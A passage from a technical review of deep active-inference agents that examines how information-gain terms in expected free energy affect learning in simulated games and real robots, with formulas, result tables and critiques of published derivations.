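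#### A useful kind of stability

Before it finds the target, the robot gets no reward for balancing the ball. It learns to balance it because dropping the ball ends the robot's chance to see the rest of the table. So an agent that seeks information can also stabilise part of its surroundings, at least when losing control would stop it from learning.

This differs from what IC2 does when it freezes a dot. The robot keeps the ball under control to move it to new places, so the entropy of the ball's position over an episode should rise. An agent rewarded for niche creation would do better to find a spot where the ball stays still and leave it there.

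The agent also learned on a real robot, without practice in simulation. It had not found the target after 5,000 steps, but by 30,000 it had learned to earn the reward. The whole run of 150,000 steps took about 21 hours. This shows the method can work outside a simulator, but Schneider and colleagues did not run the real robot without the information term.

The real system also had a hidden variable, because the cameras tracked the ball's position but not its spin, which affects whether the ball starts to roll along the finger. To handle this, Schneider and colleagues let the networks learn how variable the outcomes were, and the planner then avoided jittery movements. When the networks learned the variability too early, the agent became pessimistic and stopped moving, even though it had already found the reward several times.

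#### When does this objective equal expected free energy?

The robot maximises expected reward plus $\beta$ times the expected information gain about its model's parameters. Schneider and colleagues show that this matches expected free energy under certain assumptions:

- The agent observes the state and the reward, so the model's parameters are the only hidden variables.
- The preferred outcomes have probabilities proportional to an exponential of the reward. The strength of this preference is the inverse of the weight on information.
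- The belief and the generative model agree about how observations arise once the parameters are known.

The usual form of expected free energy adds up a separate information gain for each future step, while Schneider and colleagues calculate one gain for the whole imagined sequence. Suppose two equally likely models make opposite predictions throughout a region. One step there is enough to tell which is right, so a 30-step stay yields 1 bit in total. If each step's gain is calculated from the agent's present uncertainty, however, the gains add up to 30 bits. Tschantz and colleagues' agent adds up gains this way, so it may explore more than it needs to.

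The approximation used on the robot also departs from the theory. In the published formula, the agent compares each network's prediction with those of the other networks and leaves that network out of the average. In simulation, the networks have a fixed standard deviation of 0.001. With two networks whose predictions differed by 0.01, the formula would give about 51 nats, although choosing between two models can yield at most 0.69. The bonus therefore keeps growing as the networks' predictions diverge. It acts more like a reward for disagreement than a strict information gain, which may be part of why it works so well.

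*Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), a review of such agents, calls the method a great contribution to robotic control. But it notes that its assumptions heavily constrain the model, and concludes that the method is not a complete deep active inference agent.

### When collisions are informative

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that plans with expected free energy but has no neural networks. It divides each image into objects and groups their behaviour into clusters, one for each kind of event, such as a ball in free flight or a collision. It adds a cluster when no existing one explains what it sees, and every 500 frames it merges clusters that are similar enough. The information term measures how much the agent would learn about its model's parameters, based on counts of past events. *AXIOM* gives this term a weight of 0.1 instead of the standard 1.

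The agent played ten simple games for 10,000 steps each, with ten seeds. Agents usually gain a point for a success and lose one for a failure. The table shows the agent's average total reward and the better score of two deep agents, BBF and DreamerV3.

| Game | With information term | Without | Best deep agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −27 |
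| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −55 |

Removing the term raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are too large to put down to chance. In both games, removing the term moved the agent's score from below that of the better deep agent to above it.

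The explanation in *AXIOM* is that early in training, collisions are among the most informative events, and in these games they usually cost points. The agent therefore collides several times to learn what happens. The total counts every point lost along the way, so it charges the agent for exploring. When the designers compared only the last 1,000 frames, the term made little difference in most games. In Explode, it guided the agent for only the first few hundred steps. (As printed, the planning formula gives the information term the wrong sign, but the agent's attraction to collisions suggests that the program had it right.)

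In Cross, the player has to cross eight lanes of traffic, gaining a point for reaching the far side and losing one for each collision. The agent without the information term got the best score in the row, −7, because it stopped trying to cross after hitting a few cars, much like the surprise minimiser that scored zero in Freeway. The agent with the term kept exploring, which mostly led to more collisions.

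How the agent groups events also affects which ones count as informative. After merging, every safe step up the road belongs to one familiar cluster, while collisions with different cars stay in separate clusters, so collisions count as more informative than progress. With merging turned off, each position on the road gets its own cluster, and the far side counts as informative because the agent has rarely been there. The score in Cross then rose from −68 to −34 with the information term still in place.

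Feng and colleagues' bonus for uncertain outcomes also had mixed effects, helping their deep agent only when the target was mostly hidden.

### When is there anything to learn?

In some systems, the information term cannot affect behaviour because every action has the same expected information gain. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) discusses one such case, systems that change linearly and have Gaussian noise that is the same everywhere.

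For example, suppose an agent's belief about a position has a variance of 4 and its sensor has a noise variance of 1. One reading yields $\tfrac12\ln(1+4/1)$, or 0.80 nats, wherever the agent goes. If the noise variance drops to 0.25 near a lamp, a reading there yields 1.42 nats, so the agent has a reason to approach the lamp. The paper proves that such position-dependent noise can make information gain depend on the agent's actions again. So a null result may only mean that all the available actions were equally informative.

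An agent can also gather too much information in the wrong part of its environment. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) analyzes this mathematically for agents with a finite number of states. It measures regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the best policy. If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the agent never stops making mistakes that lose reward.

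State information gain can provably cause this kind of regret even if the agent knows exactly how its environment works and what rewards it gives. If outcomes are random and the agent can see them clearly, this gain never falls to zero, as with the object that jumps among four cells.

Model information gain fades as the agent learns the probabilities, but this can take a long time. If something has $k$ equally likely outcomes and the agent has seen it $n$ times, with $n$ much larger than $k$, the next look yields about $(k-1)/(2n)$ nats. After 1,000 looks, that is 0.0015 nats for the jumping object and about 0.05 nats for a screen that shows one of 100 random pictures. The screen is still 33 times as attractive to the agent, although both may be irrelevant to the task. In one of Kandemir and Çelikok's examples, the world can produce more than twice as many different observations as the agent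 has episodes. The agent keeps choosing a worse action because it leads to new observations.

The bonus can also fade too soon. After $n$ visits, an agent's error in estimating the value of an action has typically shrunk in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but a bonus based on model information gain has shrunk in proportion to $1/n$. Between 100 and 10,000 visits, the error falls to a tenth and the bonus to a hundredth. An agent that happens to get poor results from the best action early on may therefore stop choosing it before correcting its estimate. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a small problem in which the agent permanently abandons the best action this way with a probability of at least 1 in 24.

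The proposed remedy is the square root of the information gain, scaled by how much future rewards can vary. An agent using this term makes mistakes less often over time, but for a fixed reward its guarantee is no better than that of established methods without an information term. It has an advantage when goals keep changing in response to its actions, because knowledge of how the world works remains useful for each new goal. These are worst-case results for small problems, so they do not conflict with the successes on the mountain car and the tilted table, where the agent only has to find one goal and no random events distract it.

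## Can a picture of the goal replace the reward?

The robot that learned to balance a ball explored on its own, but its designers still had to write a reward for reaching the target. Every new task needs a new reward, and a faulty one can produce unwanted behaviour. Active inference lets designers set a goal by stating which observations the agent should prefer instead, such as a picture of the finished task. Many deep active-inference agents nevertheless took their preferences from a task's reward, and Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt argue in *Contrastive Active Inference* (2021) that this plays down what active inference could offer.

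The simplest way to use a goal image is to compare pixels. Mazzaglia and colleagues centred a Laplace distribution on each colour value in a 64-by-64 goal image. The log probability of an observation then falls in proportion to its total pixel difference from the goal.

Comparing each image with a picture of the goal gives a weak signal in Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-jointed arm must put its tip inside a target sphere. The arm covers few pixels and the background never changes, so almost any image resembles the goal image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the goal pose scored 1.00 and a very different pose scored 0.98.

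Pixel differences are also a poor measure of how far away the goal is. If a small ball covers 10 pixels, an image with the ball out of place differs from the goal image by about 20 pixels, whether the ball is just beside its goal position or across the room. Mazzaglia and colleagues give the example of a goal behind a closed door. An agent standing at the door sees nothing like the goal image, although it only has to open the door.

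### Matching images instead of redrawing them

Their alternative changes how the world model learns. Instead of a decoder that redraws each image, the model has a scoring function $f(o,z)$ that measures how well an image $o$ fits a latent state $z$. One network turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the latent state, and the score is the dot product of the two. Training minimises

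$$\mathcal F_{\text{NCE}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid o)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\mathbb{E}[f(o,z)]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(o_j,z)}\Big],$$

where $p(z)$ is the model's prediction before the image arrives and the $o_j$ are images from other moments. The model has to pick out the right image from a line-up. In Reacher, each line-up has 899 wrong images, 29 from the same episode and 870 from others. This contrastive loss replaces the reconstruction term with a lower bound on the mutual information between latent states and images, that is, how much one reveals about the other.

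This loss gives small objects more weight than image reconstruction does. A model that reconstructs images did better by ignoring the earlier four-pixel object that jumps among 25 places. When a model instead has to pick the right image from a set, knowing the object's position rules out the images that show it elsewhere. This can lower the loss by up to 3.2 nats, which is also the amount of information needed to store the position.

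The agent can then score an imagined latent state against the goal image $\tilde o$ without drawing anything:

$$\mathcal G_{\text{NCE}}=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[f(\tilde o,z)]+\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\Big[\log\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(o_j,z)}\Big]-H\big(q(a\mid z)\big).$$

A lower score is better, so the agent seeks states that fit the goal image better than they fit other images. The last term is a small bonus for varied actions. An action network chooses actions, and a utility network, much like the critic in Millidge's agent, estimates the long-run score. Both learn from imagined futures of 6 to 10 steps.

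### How much information seeking remains?

Mazzaglia and colleagues average over preferred observations instead of predicted ones, which removes almost all of the original information-seeking term. The agent therefore never calculates what it would learn from the images it is likely to see. Akgül and colleagues lost the information gain in a similar way.

The new average leaves a KL divergence between the future states in the agent's plan and those its world model predicts. Mazzaglia and colleagues assume this divergence is zero, which is sensible because the agent can then change only its actions and cannot plan on the world behaving more conveniently than the model predicts. But the assumption also removes the only other term that compares beliefs about states.

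What is left looks like mutual information between future states and preferred outcomes, and Mazzaglia and colleagues admit that calling it this is an abuse of notation. A single fixed goal image cannot carry mutual information, because it never varies. If training finds the ideal $f$, the first two terms of the score reduce to

$$-\log p(\tilde o\mid z)+\log p(\tilde o),$$

and the second part of this is the same for every plan. The agent therefore seeks states in which it would probably see the goal image, which makes this a preference term.

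Mazzaglia and colleagues compare the line-up part of the score to reducing ambiguity, since a state that fits many different images scores badly. But it favours clear states only when they look like the goal, so in the T-maze, reading the cue would earn nothing in itself.

Many world models without decoders plan by reducing the distance between a predicted embedding and the goal's embedding. Arnez and Gomez-Villa similarly interpret this distance as a preference term. They warn against treating it as an estimate of how hard the goal is to reach, because the distance is the same in both directions but the difficulty of travel may not be. For example, falling into a pit is easier than climbing out.

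### Grids and robot arms

The experiments compare four agents with similar networks. Two are versions of Dreamer that learn from the task's reward, one with a decoder and one with the contrastive loss. The other two are given a goal image instead of the reward. One reconstructs imagined observations and compares their pixels with the goal image, while the other uses the contrastive score.

In MiniGrid, an agent that sees only part of an empty grid has to reach a green square, and it earns more reward, up to 1, the sooner it arrives. The goal image shows the agent on the green square. Reacher has an easy version with a large target and a hard version with a small one. A distracting version of the easy task changes the colours and camera angle and plays a video in the background.

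| Task | Contrastive, goal image | Pixels, goal image | Dreamer | Contrastive Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid 6×6 | Close to both Dreamers | Mostly below 0.4 | Learned quickly | Learned quickly |
| MiniGrid 8×8 | Twice as consistent as pixels | Mostly below 0.4 | Learned quickly | Learned quickly |
| Reacher Easy and Hard | Fastest to learn | Failed in every run | Third fastest | Second fastest |
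| Distracting Reacher | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |

The contrastive agent and Contrastive Dreamer are the most useful pair to compare because they differ mainly in whether they have a goal image or a reward. The goal image worked better than the reward in ordinary Reacher but worse in the larger grid. Its advantage in Reacher may come from giving more frequent guidance. The reward there is zero until the arm's tip enters the sphere, while the contrastive score rises as the arm looks more like the goal image.

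States that look like the goal can also mislead the agent. In the larger grid, the agent gave high scores to all the corners, presumably because the others look like the one with the green square. The scores still rose most steeply around the green corner, but in a different layout an agent could get stuck in the wrong place.

Dreamer failed in the distracting task because its decoder used its capacity on the background videos and failed to capture the arm's pose. The contrastive agent succeeded even though its goal image had the original plain blue background, which is good evidence that it can ignore irrelevant scenery. The experiment did not test whether the agent can reach new targets, because Mazzaglia and colleagues kept the sphere in one place so that a single goal image would work for every episode.

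The results provide little evidence about information seeking. The pixel-matching agent kept the information-seeking term and did worst, but it also had a much weaker goal signal, so its failure isn't evidence against the term. Both environments also lacked a moving object that the agent could choose to stop.

### What it costs, and goals the agent has never seen

Scoring an image against a state takes 15.4 million multiply-accumulate operations, the basic unit of neural-network arithmetic, which is 13.8 times fewer than the 212.2 million needed to redraw the image. The scoring part of the model also has 3.5 times fewer parameters than the redrawing part. The saving in total running time was smaller because the agents share most of their other work. The contrastive agents took 0.84 times as long as Dreamer, while the pixel-matching agent took 3.24 times as long because it also had to draw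 the images it imagined while planning.

Mazzaglia and colleagues worry about goals that an agent has never seen. The scoring function learns from images the agent has collected, so if none of them shows the goal, the agent may settle for the most similar state it knows. They suggest adding a separate exploration method, as IC2 does with its explorer. In theory, expected free energy should make this unnecessary, but their version lacks the term that would make the agent explore.

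Later work suggests that some reconstruction is still useful. *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems* (Murata, 2026) describes an agent that mixes the two kinds of loss with a weight $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives reconstruction alone, and a very large value gives almost pure contrastive learning. On Reacher Hard and on a task of catching a ball in a cup, $\alpha=1{,}000$ worked best. Murata attributes this to reconstruction picking up large structures and contrastive learning picking up small objects. The published score for this mixture again includes the state information gain, but with a weight of 1, compared with 999 for the contrastive term.

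### Learning what to prefer at each step

A single goal image can also be wrong for most of a task. In the mountain car problem, the car first has to back away from the goal, and a preference centred on the goal penalises it for doing so. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, call this a global preference. They replace it with a local one, a network trained on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from expert runs to predict what an expert would see next. The reward for a step is

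$$R_t=\log\tilde p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t)+\log\frac{q(z_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})}{p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)}.$$

The first term is high when the agent sees what the expert would have seen, and the second estimates the information gain. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise their sum.

Averaged over 50 runs, the agent with the global preference learned very little in the mountain car task, and the one with the local preference did much better. The information-seeking term made no significant difference in mountain car, Acrobot or CartPole, though in CartPole the agent learned faster at first without it, probably because the world model was still too poor to estimate information gain. The setting numbers in the text don't match those in the table of experiments, so these findings rely on the text's description of each comparison.

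Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to use expert runs. It trains a network to copy the expert's actions and needs no practice in the environment. It did about as well as the learned preference in mountain car and better in CartPole. Noel and colleagues avoided experts by learning preferences from the sparse reward, which reduces the need for a hand-written goal but still requires a reward.

#### R-AIF

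Supplying a goal image is also impractical when the goal changes between episodes, such as when a robot must press a button that moves. In *R-AIF*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built an agent that generates its own goal at every step. Its second latent state-space model predicts the next preferred state without using the agent's actions, and a decoder can turn this state into a picture of what the agent should see next.

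The preference model starts from a small number of demonstrations and keeps learning from the agent's successes and failures. After each episode, every step receives a number $\rho_t$, which is positive if the agent succeeded and negative if it failed. Its magnitude is largest near the moment of success, or near the end of a failed episode, and shrinks for earlier steps. Training moves the predicted preferences towards states with a positive $\rho_t$ and away from states with a negative one.

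The learned goal supplements the reward instead of replacing it. At each imagined step the agent receives

$$r+\mathrm{sim}(z,\hat z)-\mathrm{IG},$$

where $r$ is the predicted task reward, $\mathrm{sim}(z,\hat z)$ measures how closely the imagined state resembles the preferred one, and $\mathrm{IG}$ is the model information gain, estimated with an ensemble. The minus sign is deliberate here. Nguyen and colleagues want the agent to take actions whose effects it can predict well, which they compare to homeostasis, the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady. They encourage exploration with separate bonuses for varied actions and for high entropy in the predicted next state.

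This combination reverses the behaviour of Tschantz and colleagues' agent. In the earlier ensemble example, R-AIF's formula penalises the agent for visiting the place where it could learn something and rewards it for visiting the noisy place. A good score for R-AIF is therefore not evidence that seeking information helps.

Nguyen and colleagues report that their agent learned faster and more stably than DreamerV3 and two earlier active-inference agents, including Millidge's, on sparse-reward robot tasks with camera images. Demonstrations alone can help a lot when rewards are sparse, so the most informative comparison would be with an agent that also had demonstrations.

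A follow-up made that kind of comparison. Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, gave their agent five demonstration episodes and report better results than reinforcement-learning agents that also learn by imitation. The new agent predicts a mixture of preferred paths, because several routes may lead to the same goal and their average may lead nowhere. Its reward is

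$$r^{o}-(r^{p}-r^{o})+\alpha H,$$

where $r^o$ is the reward predicted for the imagined state, $r^p$ is the reward predicted for the preferred state, and $H$ is the entropy of the next-state prediction. The difference in brackets is the "preference regret". If the preferred path promises 0.9 and the agent's own path 0.2, the total is −0.5 before the entropy bonus.

The subtraction may not change the agent's choices much, because the model doesn't use the agent's actions to predict the preferred states. Those states may matter more as an input to the policy network, which can use them to tell where the agent should go next. The agent still receives the task reward, and the entropy bonus, with a weight of about 0.0003, again favours unpredictability instead of information gain.

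### A robot that chooses among 64 movements

In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) kept both a goal image and the information-seeking term on a real robot. The robot arm faces a dish, a pan and a pot with a lid, along with a red ball, a blue ball or both. It must move a ball or the lid until the scene matches a goal image. The robot learned from recordings of a person operating it.

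A movement lasts 50 steps, or ten seconds, and at each step the robot sets six joint positions. The robot could never score every possible sequence of positions, so Fujii and Murata trained an action model that compresses each recorded movement into a sum of two codes, each from a list of eight. This leaves 64 abstract actions to score, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan.

The world model has a fast layer for momentary details and a slow layer for lasting facts, such as where the balls are. Another network, the abstract world model, takes the current state and an abstract action and predicts the slow state 50 steps later, without predicting the steps in between. The robot computes the expected free energy of 64 abstract actions, picks the action with the lowest value and decodes it into joint movements. Evaluating the 64 actions took 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds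 when the world model predicted every step.

Fujii and Murata compared the robot with a diffusion policy, a standard imitation method that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. They also removed the slow layer and the abstract world model in turn. The table shows success rates in percent over 164 trials.

| Robot | Red ball | Blue ball | Open lid | Close lid | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
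| Full system | 61.4 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 70.7 |
| Without slow layer | 41.4 | 51.4 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 51.2 |
| Without abstract world model | 40.0 | 21.4 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 37.2 |
| Diffusion policy | 18.6 | 25.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 24.4 |

Both parts clearly helped with the balls. The differences in opening the lid are too small to interpret, because the percentages correspond to 9 or 10 successes out of 12. Removing the abstract world model hurt accuracy as well as speed, probably because small errors build up when a model predicts 50 steps one at a time.

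This robot compares pixels, as the failed Reacher agent did. Pixel comparison works here because the robot chooses among 64 finished movements, so even a small difference in score is enough if it ranks the right outcome first. The Reacher agent needed a signal that would guide it gradually towards the goal.

The weakness may still show in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the active-inference system succeeded in 37.5% of trials and the diffusion policy in 34.8%. The active-inference system was much better at moving a slider (43.8% against 1.6%) and better with drawers (93.8% against 68.3%). The diffusion policy switched a light bulb on or off 52.6% of the time, but the active-inference system never did, perhaps because a bulb changes too few pixels.

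Most failures on the real robot came from wrong predictions. In some trials the arm grasped nothing but still completed the movement, because the model had predicted that the ball would arrive. In one prediction, red balls appeared on the dish and in the pan although the scene contained only a blue one. The recordings had never shown that movement with an empty pot.

#### Opening the lid to look

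Fujii and Murata tested exploration separately. They put the blue ball in the pan and closed the lid of the pot, which might or might not contain a red ball. They compared the scores of two actions: moving the blue ball to its goal on the dish, and opening the lid to look. A setting called the preference precision, $\gamma$, determines how much the goal image counts. With $\gamma=100$ the robot moved the ball, and with $\gamma=0.0001$ it opened the lid.

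By a rough estimate from the published scores, opening the lid gave about 1.5 nats more information than moving the ball, while the goal image favoured moving the ball by about 103,000 nats at the higher setting of $\gamma$. The choice should switch at a $\gamma$ of about 0.0015, below which the goal image has very little effect. As with the jumping object, the behaviour depends on the scale of the preferences, which a person chose by hand here for each behaviour.

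Opening the lid shows that the model can recognise an informative action in a real scene, but Fujii and Murata acknowledge that they did not test whether looking helps the robot complete a task. To test this, the robot would have to plan several movements in a row towards a goal that requires finding a ball hidden in the pot. They also did not run the goal-reaching trials without the information-seeking term, so the 70.7% success rate cannot be credited to that term.

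### Robots that move the camera

Information should be more useful to a robot that has to travel to see its goal. In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025), Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues built a navigation robot that receives a goal image. A diffusion policy proposes several possible movements, and a world model with fast and slow layers predicts where each would lead. For each movement, the robot estimates how much the predicted images would change its belief and how closely they match the goal.

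Murata describes the switch between exploring and heading for the goal as automatic, which would remove the need to set the precision by hand, as was done for the ball-moving robot. The slides support this with example scores from early and late in a journey. A count of successful journeys with and without the information-seeking term would be stronger evidence.

Murata also presents an active-vision system that chooses its next camera position. With only the information-seeking term, it collects views that help it work out how the objects are arranged. With a target image as well, it gathers such views on its way to the matching position. Each view sharpens a Gaussian belief about the scene according to

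$$\frac1{\sigma^2_{\text{new}}}=\frac1{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}}+\frac1{\sigma^2_{\text{view}}},$$

so two equally reliable views halve the variance of one. The variance can only fall, which suits a scene where nothing moves. If an object could wander off while the camera pointed elsewhere, this belief would stay sharp and become wrong, and the robot would see no need to look again.

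## Do the results survive when an agent is rebuilt and its parts are removed?

Nearly all the results so far come from agents that their own designers built, tuned and tested. In *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), Champion, Grześ, Bonheme and Bowman tried to build an expected-free-energy agent from its basic parts. Their agent solved its task only when they left out the information-seeking term. The most likely cause is their formula for that term, which penalises the agent for learning. Some earlier deep agents use a similar formula, so the problem isn't confined to this rebuild.

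### Adding one network at a time

The team chose the object-sorting task that Fountas and colleagues used. It uses dSprites, a collection of images that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart. The agent has to move squares to the bottom-left corner and the other shapes to the bottom-right corner. The reward depends on where the shape crosses the bottom edge, falling from 1 at the correct corner to 0 in the middle and −1 at the wrong corner. If the shape has not crossed after 50 actions, the episode ends with a reward of −1.

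The team built the agent in four stages, starting with an encoder and decoder, then adding a transition network, a critic and finally a policy network. They trained the agent from each stage for 500,000 steps.

Agents from the first two stages act at random. Both learned to redraw images, and the second also learned to predict image sequences, so their networks seemed to work. Each agent scored about −7,000 points in total. Deep Q-learning scored about 50,000, or one point every ten steps.

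The agent used the critic to choose actions. The team tried five versions of the score, four with some kind of information term and one with only the reward, and combined each with three rules for choosing actions. Under the first rule, the agent always takes the action with the best score. Under the second, called ε-greedy, it usually does so but sometimes acts at random, less often as training goes on. Under the third, it samples an action from a softmax of the scores.

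Only two of the 15 combinations solved the task. Both used the reward-only score, one with the ε-greedy rule and one with the best-action rule, and neither did as well as deep Q-learning.

No agent solved the task by softmax sampling, even with the reward-only score. The team suspects the critic's values were too close together. For example, if the best action has a value of 0.9 and the other three have 0.8, softmax sampling picks the best one 27% of the time, barely more than the 25% from chance. Multiplying the values by a large constant before the softmax might have fixed this. The five softmax runs are therefore weak evidence about the information term.

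The full agent, with a policy network, did worse. Fourteen of its 15 versions broke down numerically during training, including two with the reward-only score. The remaining version also used the reward-only score and did no better than random actions, so the rebuild never produced a working agent with all five networks. The information term cannot explain these failures, because the reward-only versions failed too.

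### The agent that kept choosing "down"

To find out why the critic agents failed, the team compared the networks of successful and unsuccessful agents using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two network layers respond to the same inputs. Among agents that always took the best-scoring action, the reward-only agent and the one with the standard information term responded similarly in most layers. The clearest differences were in the layers that output variances, which represent the networks' uncertainty.

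The team then fed 5,000 pairs of states and actions through each transition network. The reward-only agent's network predicted small variances for every action. The other agent's network predicted small variances for "down" but very large ones for "up", "left" and "right", which suggests it had seen little data on those three. A record of the agent's choices showed that it had indeed pressed "down" almost every time.

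This agent's information term was the KL divergence between the transition network's prediction and the encoder's belief after the next image. The agent tried to minimize this term, so it preferred actions whose results it could predict. It got better at predicting the result of "down" as it chose that action more often, while its predictions for the other actions stayed poor.

The agent settled on "down" because the reward makes it the best single action to repeat. A shape that moves straight down crosses the bottom edge at a random place, so the average reward is zero. An agent that repeats any other action never crosses that edge and gets −1 each time.

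In another test, the team trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added a fraction of the information term. Even 1% of it sharply reduced the reward the agents collected. They had time to learn from rewarded actions before the term was added, so a poor start to training cannot fully explain the drop.

### How a bonus becomes a penalty

With $q(z\mid\pi)$ for the prediction before an observation and $q(z\mid o)$ for the belief after it, the correct information-seeking term is

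$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o,z\mid\pi)}\big[\log q(z\mid\pi)-\log q(z\mid o)\big].$$

The average runs over latent states and observations that occur together. If a good sensor reads "left", for example, most of the weight should be on the latent state "left". *Deconstructing deep active inference* replaces $q(z\mid o)$ with the encoder's belief after the next image, but averages over latent states as if they were independent of that image. The result is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so adding it to a cost can only make an action look worse, as happens in van der Himst and Lanillos's score.

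The two-room example shows the effect. (This calculation does not appear in the paper.) With the 90% sensor, a first reading of "left" moves the belief from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). The correct term weights the two rooms by the new belief:

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1}=-0.53\text{ bits}.$$

The substitute contains the same logarithms but weights them by the old belief:

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1}=+0.74\text{ bits}.$$

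A reading of "right" gives the same two values. If the agent looks away, both terms are zero. An agent minimising the correct score therefore reads the sensor, and one minimising the substitute looks away. A more accurate sensor makes the mistake worse. At 99% accuracy, the information gain rises to 0.92 bits, but the penalty rises to 2.33 bits.

The same reading shows the sign of each information term the team tried. Here $p$ is the transition network's prediction, $q$ is the encoder's belief after the image, and the agent minimises the information term minus the weighted reward.

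| Information term | Value for one reading | Effect | Result with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$, the standard version | +0.74 bits | Penalises information | Failed |
| $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ | +0.53 bits | Penalises information | Failed |
| $H(p)-H(q)$ | +0.53 bits | Penalises information | Failed |
| $H(q)-H(p)$ | −0.53 bits | Rewards information | Failed; one run broke down |
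| None | 0 | None | Solved the task under two of three rules |

The reversed sign explains the standard agent's behaviour well, but not every failure, because the agent using $H(q)-H(p)$, which has the correct sign, also failed. With the ε-greedy rule, that agent's variational free energy became "not a number" after about 270,000 steps. A Gaussian's entropy has no upper limit, so very large predicted variances for rarely tried actions may have given the critic extreme values to learn, but the team did not trace the cause. This numerical failure is weak evidence for or against information seeking.

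Even a stable run with the correct sign might have shown little benefit, because the images reveal the shape and its position. The agent could still learn how its actions move the shapes. In the 2023 experiments, the reward-only agent solved the task but predicted image sequences less well than the agent acting at random, probably because it collected less varied data. A bonus for model information gain might have helped, but none of the five scores included one.

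#### Does the critic minimise or maximise?

The sign explanation assumes that the program minimised the score, but the 2023 text is inconsistent about this. Every version of the score subtracts the reward, so lower should be better, yet in the text the agent picks the action with the highest score. If the program had done that, the reward-only agent would have sought the lowest reward. Since that agent solved the task, the program presumably preferred low scores, and a penalty for surprising results would produce the collapse onto "down".

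The 2024 version, also titled *Deconstructing deep active inference*, corrects the rules for choosing actions but not the critic's training target:

$$y(a_t)=G_{t+1}(a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a_{t+1}}\hat G(z_{t+1},a_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $\hat G$ is a copy of the critic and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent tries to minimize the quantity the critic estimates, so the target should use the minimum over next actions, not the maximum. If one action at the next step has a value of −1 and another has a value of +1, the agent will take the first, but this target assumes the second. The reward-only agent's average score was 0.99 out of 1, which would be surprising if the code contained this mistake. The team released its code, so other researchers can check.

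### How much does the weight matter?

*Deconstructing deep active inference* appeared in *Neural Computation* in November 2024. The journal version leaves out the experiments with a policy network and keeps only the standard score and the reward-only score. It adds two baselines, PPO and A2C (another actor-critic algorithm). These and deep Q-learning come from a standard library and use its default settings.

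With the ε-greedy rule, the reward-only agent now beat all three baselines, whereas in the 2023 version of the study it had lost to the team's own deep Q-learning agent. The team had both revised its agent and changed the baseline, so it is hard to say which change mattered more. The agent with the standard information term still failed under all three rules for choosing actions.

The team then multiplied the reward by a weight $\psi$, which makes the information term relatively smaller. The critic predicted the larger rewards poorly, so they also tested a deeper critic. The table gives average performance with the ε-greedy rule, and the best possible score is 1.

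| Reward weight $\psi$ | Original critic: reward only | Original critic: with information term | Deeper critic: reward only | Deeper critic: with information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With a reward weight of 1,000, replacing the critic with a deeper one raised the score of the agent with the information term from 0.56 to 0.94, which nearly solved the task. This is good evidence that the rest of the agent worked and that the information term had caused the failure. It also shows how much a comparison can depend on tuning.

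The term never clearly helped. The reward-only agent scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons and only 0.03 lower in the other. The two agents become almost the same as the reward weight grows, so the later rows mostly show that the agent can ignore the term.

A KL divergence can easily outweigh a reward of at most 1 per episode. Suppose the prediction and the encoder's belief each have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one latent variable, and their means differ by 0.5. The divergence is then

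$$\frac{0.5^2}{2\times0.1^2}=12.5\text{ nats}.$$

One percent of this is 0.125 per step, which after nine steps adds up to more than the best possible reward. A reward weight of 1,000 has the same effect as keeping 0.1% of the information term. The two tests are therefore consistent, since keeping 1% did serious damage and keeping 0.1% did little damage with the deeper critic.

### Predictions that clash with the prior

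Champion's team also examined the information term without neural networks, storing all the probabilities in tables. They calculated

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(o\mid z)\,q(z\mid\pi)}\big[\ln p(z\mid o)-\ln q(z\mid\pi)\big],$$

where $p(z\mid o)$ comes from a prior $p(z)$ that may differ from the prediction $q(z\mid\pi)$. When the two matched, making the sensor less informative reduced the term towards zero, as it should. When the team kept a vague sensor and moved the prior away from the prediction, the term became strongly negative. An agent that tries to maximise this term would then avoid actions whose predicted outcomes clash with the prior, even if they were informative.

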